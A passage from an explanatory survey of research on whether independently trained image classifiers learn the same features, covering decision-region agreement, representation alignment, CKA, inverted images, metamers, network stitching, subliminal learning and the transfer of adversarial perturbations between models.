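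The 162 models differ in architecture, training images and task as well as initialisation, so we cannot tell from these results which peculiar dimensions are specific to one training run. Among 64 models trained to classify ImageNet, the average level of sharing did not differ significantly between convolutional networks, transformers and two other families. That comparison covers only how much each family shares with the rest, so two families with equal averages could still have different unshared features.

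A more decisive test would train one design several times from different random starts, then delete from one of the networks the dimensions found only in that network. If its accuracy on new photographs fell, that would show the deleted dimensions were useful. If the network also became harder to fool with small perturbations, there would be good reason to call them the imperceptible features the hypothesis describes.

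### How far decision regions repeat

Another way to find out whether the differences between runs matter is to ignore the internal dimensions and compare the networks' answers. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, did this for blends of photographs. They took three CIFAR-10 training pictures at random and considered the flat plane of images that passes through all three. A point halfway between a frog and a ship, for example, is an equal mixture of the two pictures. Each network divides such a plane into regions with different answers, and the score for two networks is the share of the plane on which they agree:

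R = average over planes of (points where both networks give the same class) / (all points tested)

The scores come from 500 planes with 2,500 points on each, and five training runs per architecture. The table gives the scores for pairs of runs with the same architecture, after ordinary training and after training with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). MLP-Mixer is a network that cuts the image into patches, as a vision transformer does, but combines them with fully connected layers instead of attention.

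| Architecture | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Agreement between runs | Agreement between runs with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.3% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| VGG-19 | 93.1% | 80.9% | 84.2% |
| Vision transformer | 75.5% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.0% | 66.5% | 68.1% |

Two runs of a ResNet-18 from different random starts assign the same class to about five sixths of the area between photographs, where they had no training examples. Somepalli and colleagues found that different convolutional architectures also produced very similar class regions, with or without skip connections. The vision transformer, the MLP-Mixer and a fully connected network all differed substantially from the convolutional networks and from one another. On one plane through photographs of an aeroplane, a frog and a bird, every run of the transformer and the Mixer had a region labelled "automobile",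 which none of the convolutional networks had.

By this measure, changing a network's design family alters its answers more than a new initialisation does. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* found the same order by attacking networks. However, the comparison partly reflects accuracy, because less accurate networks have more room to disagree. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 and their small transformer make similar predictions on test pictures, but with accuracies of 95.3% and 75.5%, the two must disagree on at least 19.8% of them. Accuracy can't explain everything, since the Mixer was more accurate than the transformer but reproduced its own regions less well across initialisations.

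How well the regions repeat also depends on the network's size. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with different numbers of filters per layer on data in which 20% of the labels were wrong. At about a sixth of the standard width, the network was just large enough to fit most of the training labels, and its regions broke into many fragments that differed from run to run. At the standard width, the network also fitted the wrong labels, but its regions were smooth again and repeated well. Among the convolutional networks, the widest was the most reproducible.

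When they fixed the initialisation and varied the random sampling of the training data instead, agreement depended on width in much the same way. A network at the unstable width is apparently sensitive to any random element in training, not just the starting weights. It is therefore safer to describe these differences as "run-specific" than as "caused by the initialisation".

High agreement on these planes is still compatible with claim 4. A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 numbers, but each plane covers only two directions, both of them visible differences between photographs. An adversarial perturbation will usually point outside the plane. Two runs could agree on every mixture of a frog and a ship and still be vulnerable to different faint patterns, because the test hardly ever adds such patterns. The result therefore bears more on claim 5 than on claim 4, because it shows that well-trained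 networks of one family treat visible content in nearly the same way.

### Rotating networks into a common space

Some apparent differences between networks are only differences in the coordinates they use to represent images. Suppose a network with two units responds to a picture of a dog with (1, 0) and to a picture of a cup with (0, 1), while another network responds with (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The two look unrelated when compared unit by unit, but rotating the first network's responses by 90 degrees counterclockwise gives exactly the second's. The distance between the dog and the cup is the same in both networks, and a later layer could undo the rotation.

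Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, removed such differences from 21 classifiers at once, including ResNets, VGGs and several kinds of transformer. Their procedure has two steps, which it repeats until the result settles:

1. Rotate or reflect each network's activations so that they lie as close as possible to a common template. Distances between images within a network stay the same.
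2. Replace the template with the average of the rotated activations.

They then applied the rotations to 5,000 images not used to fit them. They took one network's response to an image and looked for the closest response in another network. The closest match was the response to the same image 64% to 87% of the time, depending on the network, compared with 0.02% for guessing.

The match is strong but far from complete. Along a single dimension of the common space, a network's average correlation with the others ranged from 0.35 for AlexNet to 0.53 for the largest ResNet. Even at 0.53, the networks share only about 28% of the variation. Finding the right image is easier than these correlations suggest because the evidence adds up over many dimensions. With 1,000 independent dimensions that each correlate at 0.4, the similarity between two networks' responses to the same image would be about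 0.4, while for two unrelated images it would seldom be further from zero than 0.1. Images can therefore be matched successfully even if the networks have many features they do not share.

Saha and colleagues also gave each image a consistency score, which measures how similarly two networks respond to it, averaged over all pairs of networks. Scores rose with how typical an image was of its class and with how many networks gave it the same label. High-scoring images showed clearly visible examples of their class, while low-scoring ones tended to be cluttered, unusual or ambiguous.

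When convolutional networks disagreed with one another about an image, transformers tended to disagree with one another about it too. Disagreement scores for untrained networks were largely unrelated to those for trained ones. Disagreement therefore seems to depend a good deal on the image, and less on the design of the network. This fits a simple explanation that networks differ most where the visible evidence is weak, which does not require each network to have its own set of faint patterns.

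This result doesn't rule out model-specific imperceptible features either. A consistency score measures how much the networks differ on an image, but not what each of them responded to. When the visible evidence is weak, faint evidence may influence a network more, so such features could produce the same result.

The link to human difficulty is also weaker than the example images suggest. Saha and colleagues compared the scores with measurements of how easily people remember, name and recognise pictures, and found no statistically significant differences. The claim that networks disagree on images that people also find difficult is therefore based on the researchers' impression of the images. The study used only one trained network per architecture, so it cannot separate the effects of architecture and initialisation.

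### A student that learns digits from noise

An experiment reported by Cloud, Le and colleagues in 2025 seems to show that a shared initialisation matters a great deal. It uses distillation, in which one network, the student, trains to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Somepalli and colleagues had found that distillation usually makes a student's decision regions more like its teacher's. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's abilities even from outputs unrelated to those abilities, an effect they call subliminal learning.

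Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the version of this experiment that uses handwritten digits:

1. Build a small fully connected network with 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three extra ones with no meaning, and make two copies with the same random weights.
2. Train the first copy, the teacher, to classify MNIST digits. The training takes no account of the three extra outputs, which change only because the layers beneath them change.
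3. Show both copies 60,000 images of random noise, and train the second copy, the student, to match the teacher's three extra outputs.
4. Test the student on real digits, using the ten outputs that it never trained.

Over 100 repetitions, the student classified an average of 55.3% of the digits correctly, although it had not been trained on any digits or labels. Guessing would give about 10%.

A short calculation shows why a common starting point helps. Let d be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that describes how the extra outputs respond to small changes in the weights. At first the student's extra outputs differ from the teacher's by roughly J·d. If the student reduces the squared difference by a small step of size η, its weights change by η·Jᵀ·J·d. To see whether this takes it in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

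d · (η·Jᵀ·J·d) = η·|J·d|² ≥ 0

The result cannot be negative, so the student's first step never moves it away from the teacher. If the student starts from different weights, this guarantee no longer holds, because the student's J differs from the teacher's and the outputs also differ for reasons unrelated to digits.

The calculation covers only one small step, but the tendency continues in practice. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's updates also reduced its error on digits at about 78% of steps, although the updates were almost at right angles to the direction that reduces this error fastest (average cosine similarity 0.0075). When they removed this slight overlap from each update, the student still learned to match the extra outputs, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%.

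*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how much the starting weights matter, using a network with a single hidden layer.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same initial weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different initial weights | 9.5% |
| Same initial weights, only the layers before the outputs train | 73.1% |
| Same initial weights, only the extra outputs' own weights train | 8.4% |
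| No training on the teacher's outputs | 8.4% |

A student now seems able to learn without sharing the teacher's initialisation, despite the result in the second row and researchers' early understanding of the effect. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) show with the same kind of digit classifier that the two networks don't need closely matched starting weights as long as their output layers are compatible. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a preference for a particular animal could pass between small language models with different initial weights, though usually much more weakly.

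The experiment provides little evidence about imperceptible features in photographs, regardless of how the dependence on initialisation turns out. The student's training images are random noise, so they contain no faint traces of a 3 or a 7. The information about digits is in the numbers that the student has to reproduce, and the noise is used only to get those numbers from the teacher. Li, Ying and colleagues found that noise works better for this purpose than real pictures of digits.

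In the digit experiment, a student whose initial weights differ from the teacher's fails because it can't extract the information in the teacher's extra outputs. Two classifiers could recognise every digit by the same strokes and still produce unrelated values on the three untrained outputs. By contrast, the relabelled pictures of Ilyas and colleagues held their useful information in the pixels, where networks with other initial weights could learn from it.

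## Comparing the features that different models use

Many comparisons of networks, including Chen and Bonner's universality scores, rely on ordinary photographs, where features such as dog ears and dog fur tend to appear together. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) illustrates the problem with two imaginary networks, one with a unit that responds only to cat ears and the other with a unit that responds only to cat tails.

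### How CKA measures similarity

The most popular similarity score is CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. It compares one layer of each network on the same set of images. Let R be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let R′ be the same table for the other network. After subtracting each column's average from its entries,

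CKA(R, R′) = ‖R′ᵀR‖² / ( ‖RᵀR‖ · ‖R′ᵀR′‖ )

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is large when units in one network rise and fall together with units in the other, and the denominator scales the score to between 0 and 1. Rotating a network's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves the score unchanged.

If each network has only one unit, CKA is the square of the correlation between the two units. Suppose one network's unit detects cat ears and the other's detects cat tails. Of 100 photographs, 50 show cats, with the ears visible in 45, the tail in 45 and both in 40. The correlation between the units is then 0.80 and CKA is 0.64, although the networks have no feature in common.

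CKA also gives little weight to features that vary only slightly. Suppose two networks share one feature with a standard deviation of 3, and each also has ten features of its own with a standard deviation of 1, all uncorrelated. In each network, the squared variance of the shared feature is 81 and the squared variances of the other ten add up to 10, so CKA is 81/91, or 0.89, even though the shared feature accounts for less than half of the total variance. This matters for imperceptible features because a feature can vary little across ordinary photographs and still affect a network's predictions if the final layer gives it a large weight.

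Klabunde and colleagues list further faults that other researchers have found: a few images can dominate the score, the choice of images can determine the result in early layers, and the scores are generally brittle. Switching to another measure doesn't necessarily help. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) found in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that existing measures have different weaknesses, and that in some settings all of them seem to fail.

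### Separating features that occur together

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, avoided the ear-and-tail problem by using inverted images, which they made much as Ilyas and colleagues had. Over 2,000 small steps, they altered a seed photograph s to reduce its distance from a target photograph t with a different label:

‖R(s) − R(t)‖ / ‖R(t)‖

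R stands for the activations in the network's second-to-last layer. The researchers then ran the inverted images through the same network and another one, and computed CKA between the two networks' activations.

In Jones's example, the seed is a toucan and the target is a cat. Inverting the cat through the tail network produces a toucan with a cat's tail. Adding ears would not bring the activations closer to the target's, so the search does not add them. The result activates the tail unit but not the ear unit. The search has to move gradually from the seed because many images would produce the right activations, including the original photograph of the cat with its ears.

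The researchers compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet. Their similarity, measured by CKA, averaged 0.67 on ordinary photographs and was much lower on inverted images. They found that a network became more similar to every other architecture as its robustness increased, regardless of how robust the other network was. They proposed a "modified universality hypothesis" that diverse architectures will learn similar features if training constrains them strongly enough, for example by requiring robustness.

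This result matters for the wider hypothesis because adversarial training discourages non-robust features. If networks become more alike when they stop relying on these features, then the features were probably a large part of what differed between them. That would support claims 3 and 4, and the similarity of the remaining features would support claim 5. But the result has at least two other possible explanations. Robustness may just be so demanding that few solutions achieve it, or the inverted images of standard networks may be adversarial inputs, which would make them a poor basis for comparing networks.

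### Networks that differ only in initialisation

Comparing nine architectures cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of initialisation. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method at about the same time in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They applied it to pairs of ResNet-18s that differed only in initialisation. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, either normally or adversarially with an L2 budget of 1.

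They started from random noise instead of a photograph and altered it until network A represented it almost exactly as it represented a chosen photograph. They then measured how similarly network B represented the photograph and the altered noise:

score = CKA( B's activations for the photographs, B's activations for the inverted images )

A score near 1 means that pairs of images that produce similar activations in A also produce similar activations in B. An invariance is a change to an image that leaves a network's activations the same, so the score measures how far B shares A's invariances. The table also shows how often A and B assigned the same class to an inverted image.

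| Network that produced the images | Network that viewed them | CKA on ordinary images | Shared-invariance score | Same class on inverted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, run 1 | Standard, run 2 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 35% |
| Standard, run 2 | Standard, run 1 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 52% |
| Robust, run 1 | Robust, run 2 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 90% |
| Robust, run 2 | Robust, run 1 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 89% |
| Robust | Standard | 0.54 | 0.51 | 56% |
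| Standard | Robust | 0.54 | 0.41 | 14% |

On ordinary images, the two standard runs look almost identical, slightly more so than the two robust runs. On inverted images, the standard runs agree on the class only about a third to a half of the time, while the robust runs agree about 90%. The standard runs had the same architecture, data and training method, so this is good evidence that some of their differences are specific to the individual run.

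In the last two rows, the standard network agreed with the robust one on more than half of the robust network's images, but the robust network agreed with the standard one on the standard network's images barely more often than guessing would. Jones and colleagues also found an asymmetric overlap between robust networks and standard networks of many architectures, and concluded that the features of the two kinds of network are highly entangled.

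The asymmetry fits Springer and colleagues' idea that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible things. An image of a dog's whole head includes the texture of its nose, so a standard network that relies on the texture will respond to it. But a robust network that relies on the whole head won't respond to an image that contains only the texture.

Nanda and colleagues found that standard networks shared more in their early layers than in their later ones, while robust networks shared a lot in all layers. Among standard networks, ResNets shared more with one another than with VGG networks, so architecture has an effect as well as initialisation. Adversarial training increased sharing between architectures, and also between networks trained on different datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

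The researchers also searched for worst-case images, which network A represents like the original photograph and network B represents as differently as possible. On these images, scores fell below 0.1 even for the two robust runs. Robust networks therefore do not share all their invariances, although images designed to separate two networks give little idea of how much the networks usually share.

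A low score also doesn't show that network A uses a feature that B lacks. An inverted image keeps whatever A responds to. If B fails to recognise the image, B may depend on something that A doesn't use, or the leftover noise may affect B but not A.

### Metamers shown to people and other networks

To relate differences between networks to what people can see, researchers have to show the same images to networks and people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues did this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), using what they call model metamers, which are images made by inverting a network's representations. The name comes from colour perception, where metamers are different mixtures of wavelengths that look identical.

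They made metamers of 400 photographs from 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven, starting each one from noise and taking 24,000 steps. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's better than chance by three measures and the network gave both images the same category. Online participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds, then clicked on an icon to choose its category, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people recognised 89% of ordinary photographs, and the online participants did about as well or better.

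The researchers tested ten standard networks, five trained on ImageNet and five that had also trained on larger datasets. Metamers made from early layers looked much like the original photographs. Participants recognized metamers from later layers less often and were near chance on those from the last layers, although the networks still classified them correctly. Many of these images looked like noise, and the participants' answers showed no reliable pattern.

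Metamers from four networks trained without labels became unrecognisable in the same way, so training with labels did not explain the effect. Neither did reliance on texture, since metamers were just as hard to recognise when they came from two networks that had been encouraged to use shape by training on images with altered textures.

People recognised significantly more late-layer metamers from adversarially trained networks than from standard ones, though they still recognised ordinary photographs more often. Training on random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones did not have this benefit.

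Feather and colleagues then showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The others generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50, but did better with those from robust ResNet-50s. Across 219 layers of the various networks, other networks largely recognised the same metamers that people did. The researchers conclude that the mismatch between networks and people comes largely from "idiosyncratic" invariances, meaning those specific to a particular model.

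This is close to what the wider hypothesis predicts, because other networks usually cannot recognise the metamers that people cannot recognise. However, the correlation across layers is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes early layers, whose metamers resemble the original photographs and are easy for both people and networks to recognise. Layer depth alone would therefore produce some correlation. The failure of other networks to recognise the ResNet-50's late-layer metamers is better evidence, but it does not show whether the invariances are specific to an architecture or to a training run, because the networks differed in architecture and training method as well as initialisation.

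### A wider test of robust networks

Klabunde and colleagues tested the modified universality hypothesis on three datasets. They compared seven convolutional architectures on ImageNet, seven on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The networks ranged from standard ones to robust ones trained with an L2 budget of 3, or 1 on CIFAR-10. In addition to CKA, the researchers used three other measures of similarity:

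- Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible, then measures the distance that remains.
- Jaccard similarity finds each image's ten nearest neighbours in both networks and divides the number they share by the number of different neighbours in total. If five of the ten are the same, the score is 5/15, or 0.33.
- Representation topology divergence compares the overall shape of the two sets of activations, such as how they form connected groups.

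Similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets when measured on inverted images, but on ordinary images it rose consistently only on ImageNet. For ordinary images from ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, only Jaccard similarity was significantly related to robustness. The networks trained on ImageNet100 were already very similar by these measures, while those trained on CIFAR-10 were not. The first study used only ImageNet, so its result on ordinary images seems to depend on the dataset, while its result on inverted images holds more widely.

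The networks in the CIFAR-10 comparison varied widely in quality, which weakens the comparison. The standard ones ranged from 81.5% to 94.2% accuracy, and those trained with a budget of 1 ranged from 57.5% to 86.1%. Some may not have trained well enough to reveal a common solution. The inversions also took only three steps, whereas those of Jones and colleagues took 2,000. An image may still be far from its target after three steps, in which case both networks would partly be responding to the seed.

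The networks' predictions showed a different trend from their activations. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, robust networks agreed on the class less often than standard ones did. Their lower accuracy may partly explain this. The standard versions of ResNet-18 and the widest ResNet were 69.8% and 77.9% accurate, so they must agree on at least 48% of photographs and can agree on at most 92%. The most robust versions were 53.1% and 69.7% accurate, which lowers the limits to 23% and 83%. Relative to this possible range, agreement rose with robustness, although Klabunde and colleagues consider the lower limit unrealistic. They also point out that robust networks could have agreed much more than they did.

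The researchers checked whether robust networks gave different answers on the photographs they represented least similarly, and found that the networks did not. By three of the four measures, the networks' activations were more similar on photographs where their answers differed. By the fourth, Jaccard similarity, they were slightly less similar, but the difference was less than one neighbour in ten.

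This left the final layer as the likely source of the disagreement. Klabunde and colleagues replaced it with a new one in each of the most robust networks and trained only that layer on ImageNet for 30 epochs (passes through the data). Except for pairs that included the ResNet-18, which performed poorly, the networks then agreed more often than either the original robust networks or the standard ones, even though the new layers made them less accurate. The original robust networks therefore seem to have had much the same features available but weighted them differently. The researchers suggest that the final layer may not have had time to settle, because the layers below it keep changing for most of the training.

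### Other explanations for the similarity of robust networks

According to a SciTechDaily article about the Los Alamos research, adversarial training narrows the search for a solution, so diverse architectures end up with similar ones. If that is all it does, robust networks might share features that standard networks never had. Their similarity would then be little evidence of how standard networks differ.

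But robust networks also have more in common with networks outside their group. Jones and colleagues found that making a network more robust increased its similarity even to less robust networks. *Uncovering Universal Features* argues that the features of slightly robust networks tend to overlap with those of all other networks trained on the same data. Feather and colleagues make a similar argument from metamers. Adversarial training made a network's metamers easier for other networks to recognise, which would not have happened if it had replaced one set of model-specific invariances with another.

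The results for CIFAR-10 are less clear. A standard ResNet-18 scored 0.51 on images from a robust one, lower than the 0.56 and 0.61 that the two standard runs scored on each other's images. By this measure, adversarial training did not bring the network closer to standard networks of its own architecture.

Nanda and colleagues also compared three ways of making a ResNet-18 robust, namely adversarial training and the related methods TRADES and MART. The networks had similar accuracy and robustness, but most pairs trained by different methods had shared-invariance scores of only about 0.5. The exception was the pair trained by adversarial training and TRADES, which scored higher. This suggests that networks can be similarly robust without learning the same invariances.

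This result counts just as much against the idea that adversarial training reveals a common core by removing whatever differs between networks. All three methods discourage non-robust features, yet most of these pairs had no more in common than two networks given standard training. Much of the similarity between robust networks may therefore come from their shared training method.

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) seem to find the opposite in *Understanding robust learning through the lens of representation similarities*. They report that robust networks have very similar activations even when the training perturbations look quite different. But they measured similarity with CKA without inverting any images, so their networks could have relied on different features that occur together, such as ears and tails.

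The remaining explanation is that inverted images of standard networks are adversarial inputs, which they clearly are by one definition. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) notes that it is easy to find two images that look entirely different but have nearly the same activations in a standard network. An image inverted through a standard network also looks much like its seed, so a person may see a toucan in an image that the network classifies as a cat. If another network also classifies the image as a toucan, the inversion has failed to transfer, as many adversarial perturbations do.

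Despite this failure, the two networks might still use the same features on ordinary photographs if the inversion exploits a bug rather than a useful feature. But bugs cannot be the whole explanation, because the networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on images of this kind did well on ordinary photographs.

Those results also limit how model-specific the features can be. A network already trained on ordinary photographs may barely respond to another network's inverted images, but a new network can learn from them. This suggests that many of these features are available to every network, and that each network comes to rely on some more than others during training. If so, a difference in how two networks respond to a faint pattern would not show that only one of them could have learned it.

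Metamers also expose differences between networks that ordinary tests of adversarial vulnerability miss. Feather and colleagues compared 25 adversarially trained networks and found no significant relationship between a network's robustness and how easily people recognised its metamers (a rank correlation of 0.31). This suggests that vulnerability to attack is not the only reason people fail to recognise metamers. They also tested two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One smoothed its activations before discarding pixels, to prevent fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones, and the other began with filters modelled on the visual cortex. People recognised the smoothed version's metamers much more easily, mainly those from the middle layers.

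Adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise, but the amount of robustness it produces does not seem to be the reason. Feather said in MIT News' *Study: Deep neural networks don't see the world the way we do* (2023) that "we don't really know why it has that effect". Smoother images explain only part of the effect. When the researchers made metamers of a standard AlexNet and penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, people recognised more of them, but fewer than those from an adversarially trained AlexNet.

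### Joining two networks together

Stitching compares networks by testing whether one can use another's activations, which doesn't require unnatural images. In *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, Balogh and Jelasity (2023) joined the early layers of one ResNet-18 to the later layers of another. They kept both parts fixed and trained only a connection between them, which could only take weighted sums of the activations at each position and add a constant. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10.

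Stitching worked at every layer when the connection was trained for ordinary accuracy, whether the networks were robust or standard. But this does not show that the networks use the same features, because the connection could feed the output of an ear unit into the second network in place of a tail unit's output, and the combined network would still classify most cats correctly.

Accuracy under attack is a stricter test. Balogh and Jelasity therefore also trained the connection on adversarial images, with these results:

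| Early layers | Later layers | Does the combined network stay robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | Yes, at any layer |
| Standard | Robust | To some extent, if the join is very close to the input |
| Robust | Standard | Yes, if the join is close to the output |
| Standard | Standard | No |

The middle layers of a standard network apparently no longer provide robust features that a robust network's later layers can use. The last layers, however, are largely interchangeable, even between a network trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on the house numbers of SVHN. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that activations near the output already form a separate cluster for each class, and that a simple connection can match one set of clusters to another. Similarity in the last layers may therefore come more from the shared task of sorting images into ten classes than from shared visual features.

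They also cut a robust network in two and rejoined it to itself, training the connection for accuracy on ordinary images. At almost every layer where they did this, the network became more accurate, and it could lose much of its robustness. The connection can only reweight and combine activations that the network has already computed, so the robust network must still have contained useful but non-robust information that its later layers gave little weight.

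When Klabunde and colleagues retrained the final layers of robust networks on ordinary photographs, the networks also became somewhat less robust. Adversarial training may therefore weaken some non-robust features without removing them. If so, two robust networks could have a high CKA score and still contain different non-robust features, because features that vary little hardly affect the score.

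## Transfer of adversarial perturbations between models

Perturbations computed on one network often fool another, even one with a different architecture. This is the main evidence against claims 3 and 4, because such transfer would be rare if each network relied on its own imperceptible features. Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by proposing that different networks learn similar non-robust features. How well the evidence supports this explanation depends on which networks share a vulnerability, and on whether the second network gives the same wrong answer as the first or a different one.

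### Learning from another network's perturbations

Ilyas and colleagues tested their explanation with their next-class set of relabelled pictures, whose perturbations came from a standard ResNet-50. They trained five architectures on this set and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary pictures, which indicates how well that architecture can learn the non-robust features the ResNet-50 used. They then measured how often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled standard networks with the same five architectures.

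The architectures that learned more from the perturbed set were also easier to fool. The trend held when the researchers counted only cases where the second network predicted the attacker's chosen class.

This links transfer to useful features, because a bug common to two networks would make both misclassify images, but training on it would not help either network classify ordinary pictures. But the result also supports claim 3. If every architecture learned the ResNet-50's non-robust features equally well, all five would have had similar accuracies and transfer rates, and there would have been no trend. Ilyas and colleagues allow for such differences, since they expect transfer only to classifiers that use the features "in a similar manner".

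### Any wrong answer or the same wrong answer

Transfer is untargeted when the second network gives any wrong answer, and targeted when it gives the wrong class the attacker chose. Untargeted transfer is weak evidence of a shared feature, because a perturbation may simply disturb the second network, as a single wave pattern did to four architectures. Disturbance alone would seldom produce one chosen class out of 1,000, so *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) treats targeted transfer as a sign that two networks rely on similar information and use it in the same way.

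Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues counted both kinds of mistake in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2021). In one experiment, they perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images towards randomly chosen classes, with an L2 budget of 1, and tested a VGG-16 on them. They computed the perturbations first on a ResNet-18 alone and then on the ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together.

| Outcome | Computed on ResNet-18 | Computed on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 |
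|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| ResNet-18 fooled, VGG-16 still correct | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| Both fooled, different wrong classes | 250 | 216 |
| Both fooled, same wrong class | 426 | 842 |

Of the 4,586 perturbations that fooled the ResNet-18 in the first column, 85% did not fool the VGG-16. When the VGG-16 was wrong, in 63% of cases it chose the same wrong class as the ResNet-18, compared with the 11% expected from picking at random among the nine wrong classes. General disruption of the image therefore does not explain most of the errors that transferred.

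Adding the DenseNet-121 to the attack nearly doubled the number of shared mistakes, but the perturbations fooled the ResNet-18 much less often. Waseda and colleagues suggest that the combined attack replaced features specific to the ResNet-18 with features that several networks use. Its ten steps may also have been too few. In another experiment with the same limit on perturbation size, a 100-step search made a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 each predict a different chosen class on 95.4% of pictures, so fooling two networks at once is not difficult in itself.

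With only ten classes, two networks will sometimes make the same mistake by chance. Waseda and colleagues therefore also used photographs of 100 types of aircraft, where the VGG-16 would match the ResNet-18's wrong class by chance in about 1% of its mistakes. With randomly chosen targets, it did so in 6.0% to 9.8% of its mistakes, depending on the attack. This is well above chance, but in more than 90% of its mistakes the VGG-16 still chose a different class from the ResNet-18.

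Agreement was much higher for untargeted attacks. Even when the two networks predicted different classes after a one-step untargeted attack, the classes tended to be aircraft from the same manufacturer. Part of this agreement may come from visible similarity, because two networks that misclassify one Boeing may both predict another Boeing. Random targets largely avoid this problem.

The same study also found that, across its three main datasets, adversarial examples transferred more often between networks from the same architecture family and more often caused the same mistake. Some differences between training runs don't come from the initialisation, because they remained even when two runs had the same architecture and initial weights and differed only in chance events during training, such as the order of the pictures. On STL-10, a ten-class set of 96-pixel photographs, a one-step targeted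 attack made such pairs of networks give different wrong answers about 20% of the time. Larger perturbations on CIFAR-10 produced more shared mistakes without reducing the number of different ones.

### One perturbation with two meanings

Waseda and colleagues suspected that a single perturbation can contain useful features of two classes, and that networks disagree because they respond to different features. To test this, they computed perturbations that made two networks assign different, randomly chosen classes to the same picture. They labelled each perturbed picture with the first network's class, trained new networks on these pictures, and tested them on ordinary ones. They repeated this with the second network's class. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. The two networks in each same-architecture pair also had the same initial weights.

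| Networks attacked | Label | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18's class | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | VGG-16's class | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18s | First network's class | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Two ResNet-18s | Second network's class | 59.2% | 58.9% |
| Two VGG-16s | First network's class | 63.5% | 68.8% |
| Two VGG-16s | Second network's class | 11.0% | 73.1% |

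New networks usually learned a good deal from either set of labels, though because the labels were random, faint traces of visible features may have helped. Unlike Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations, these perturbations contain useful information about both classes, even though the two attacked networks disagree. This suggests that networks can differ in how they use useful features, not only in their bugs. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a bug could still have pushed each network towards one class or the other.

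The 10.2% may reflect a problem with training rather than an inability of a ResNet-18 to learn the features a VGG-16 uses, since a network that failed to train would also score about 10%. The same problem may explain why a new ResNet-18 reached 11.0% with the class chosen for one VGG-16 but 63.5% with the class chosen for another that had the same architecture and initial weights. On STL-10, a new ResNet-18 learned from the VGG-16's labels almost as well as a new VGG-16 did (53.7% and 56.0%).

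In the supplement to the version published in 2023, Waseda and colleagues use a simple model to show how far differences in weights alone can prevent transfer. Suppose two classifiers use the same 1,000 weak features. Each feature averages +0.11 for one class and −0.11 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so no single feature separates the classes well. Classifier A gives the features weights from 1 to 1,000 in order, and classifier B uses the same weights in reverse order. Both classify about 99.9% of ordinary inputs correctly.

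An adversary now shifts each of the first 500 features by 0.22 against the correct class, which reverses their averages. The accuracy of each classifier becomes

accuracy = Φ( 0.11 · (sum of weights on unchanged features − sum of weights on reversed features) / √(sum of squared weights) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For classifier A, the difference between the sums is 375,250 − 125,250 = 250,000, and the square root is about 18,271. Φ(1.5) gives an accuracy of about 93%. For classifier B the difference is −250,000, and accuracy falls to about 7%. The perturbation ruins one classifier and barely affects the other, although they use exactly the same features.

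### Transfer as a measure of similarity

Hwang, Han and colleagues used transfer to compare 69 ImageNet architectures in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*. To keep differences in accuracy from distorting the comparison, they chose networks that were between 79% and 83% accurate. They used untargeted perturbations of up to 8/255 per value and 5,000 pictures, and for each pair of networks counted only pictures that both classified correctly. The score is

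similarity = ln( 100 × share of pictures fooled, averaged over both directions )

If every perturbation worked on both networks, the score would be ln 100, or about 4.61. The researchers also retrained two of the architectures, ResNet-50 and the small vision transformer ViT-S, in various ways. The table gives average scores and the approximate share of pictures each corresponds to.

| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
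|---|---|---|
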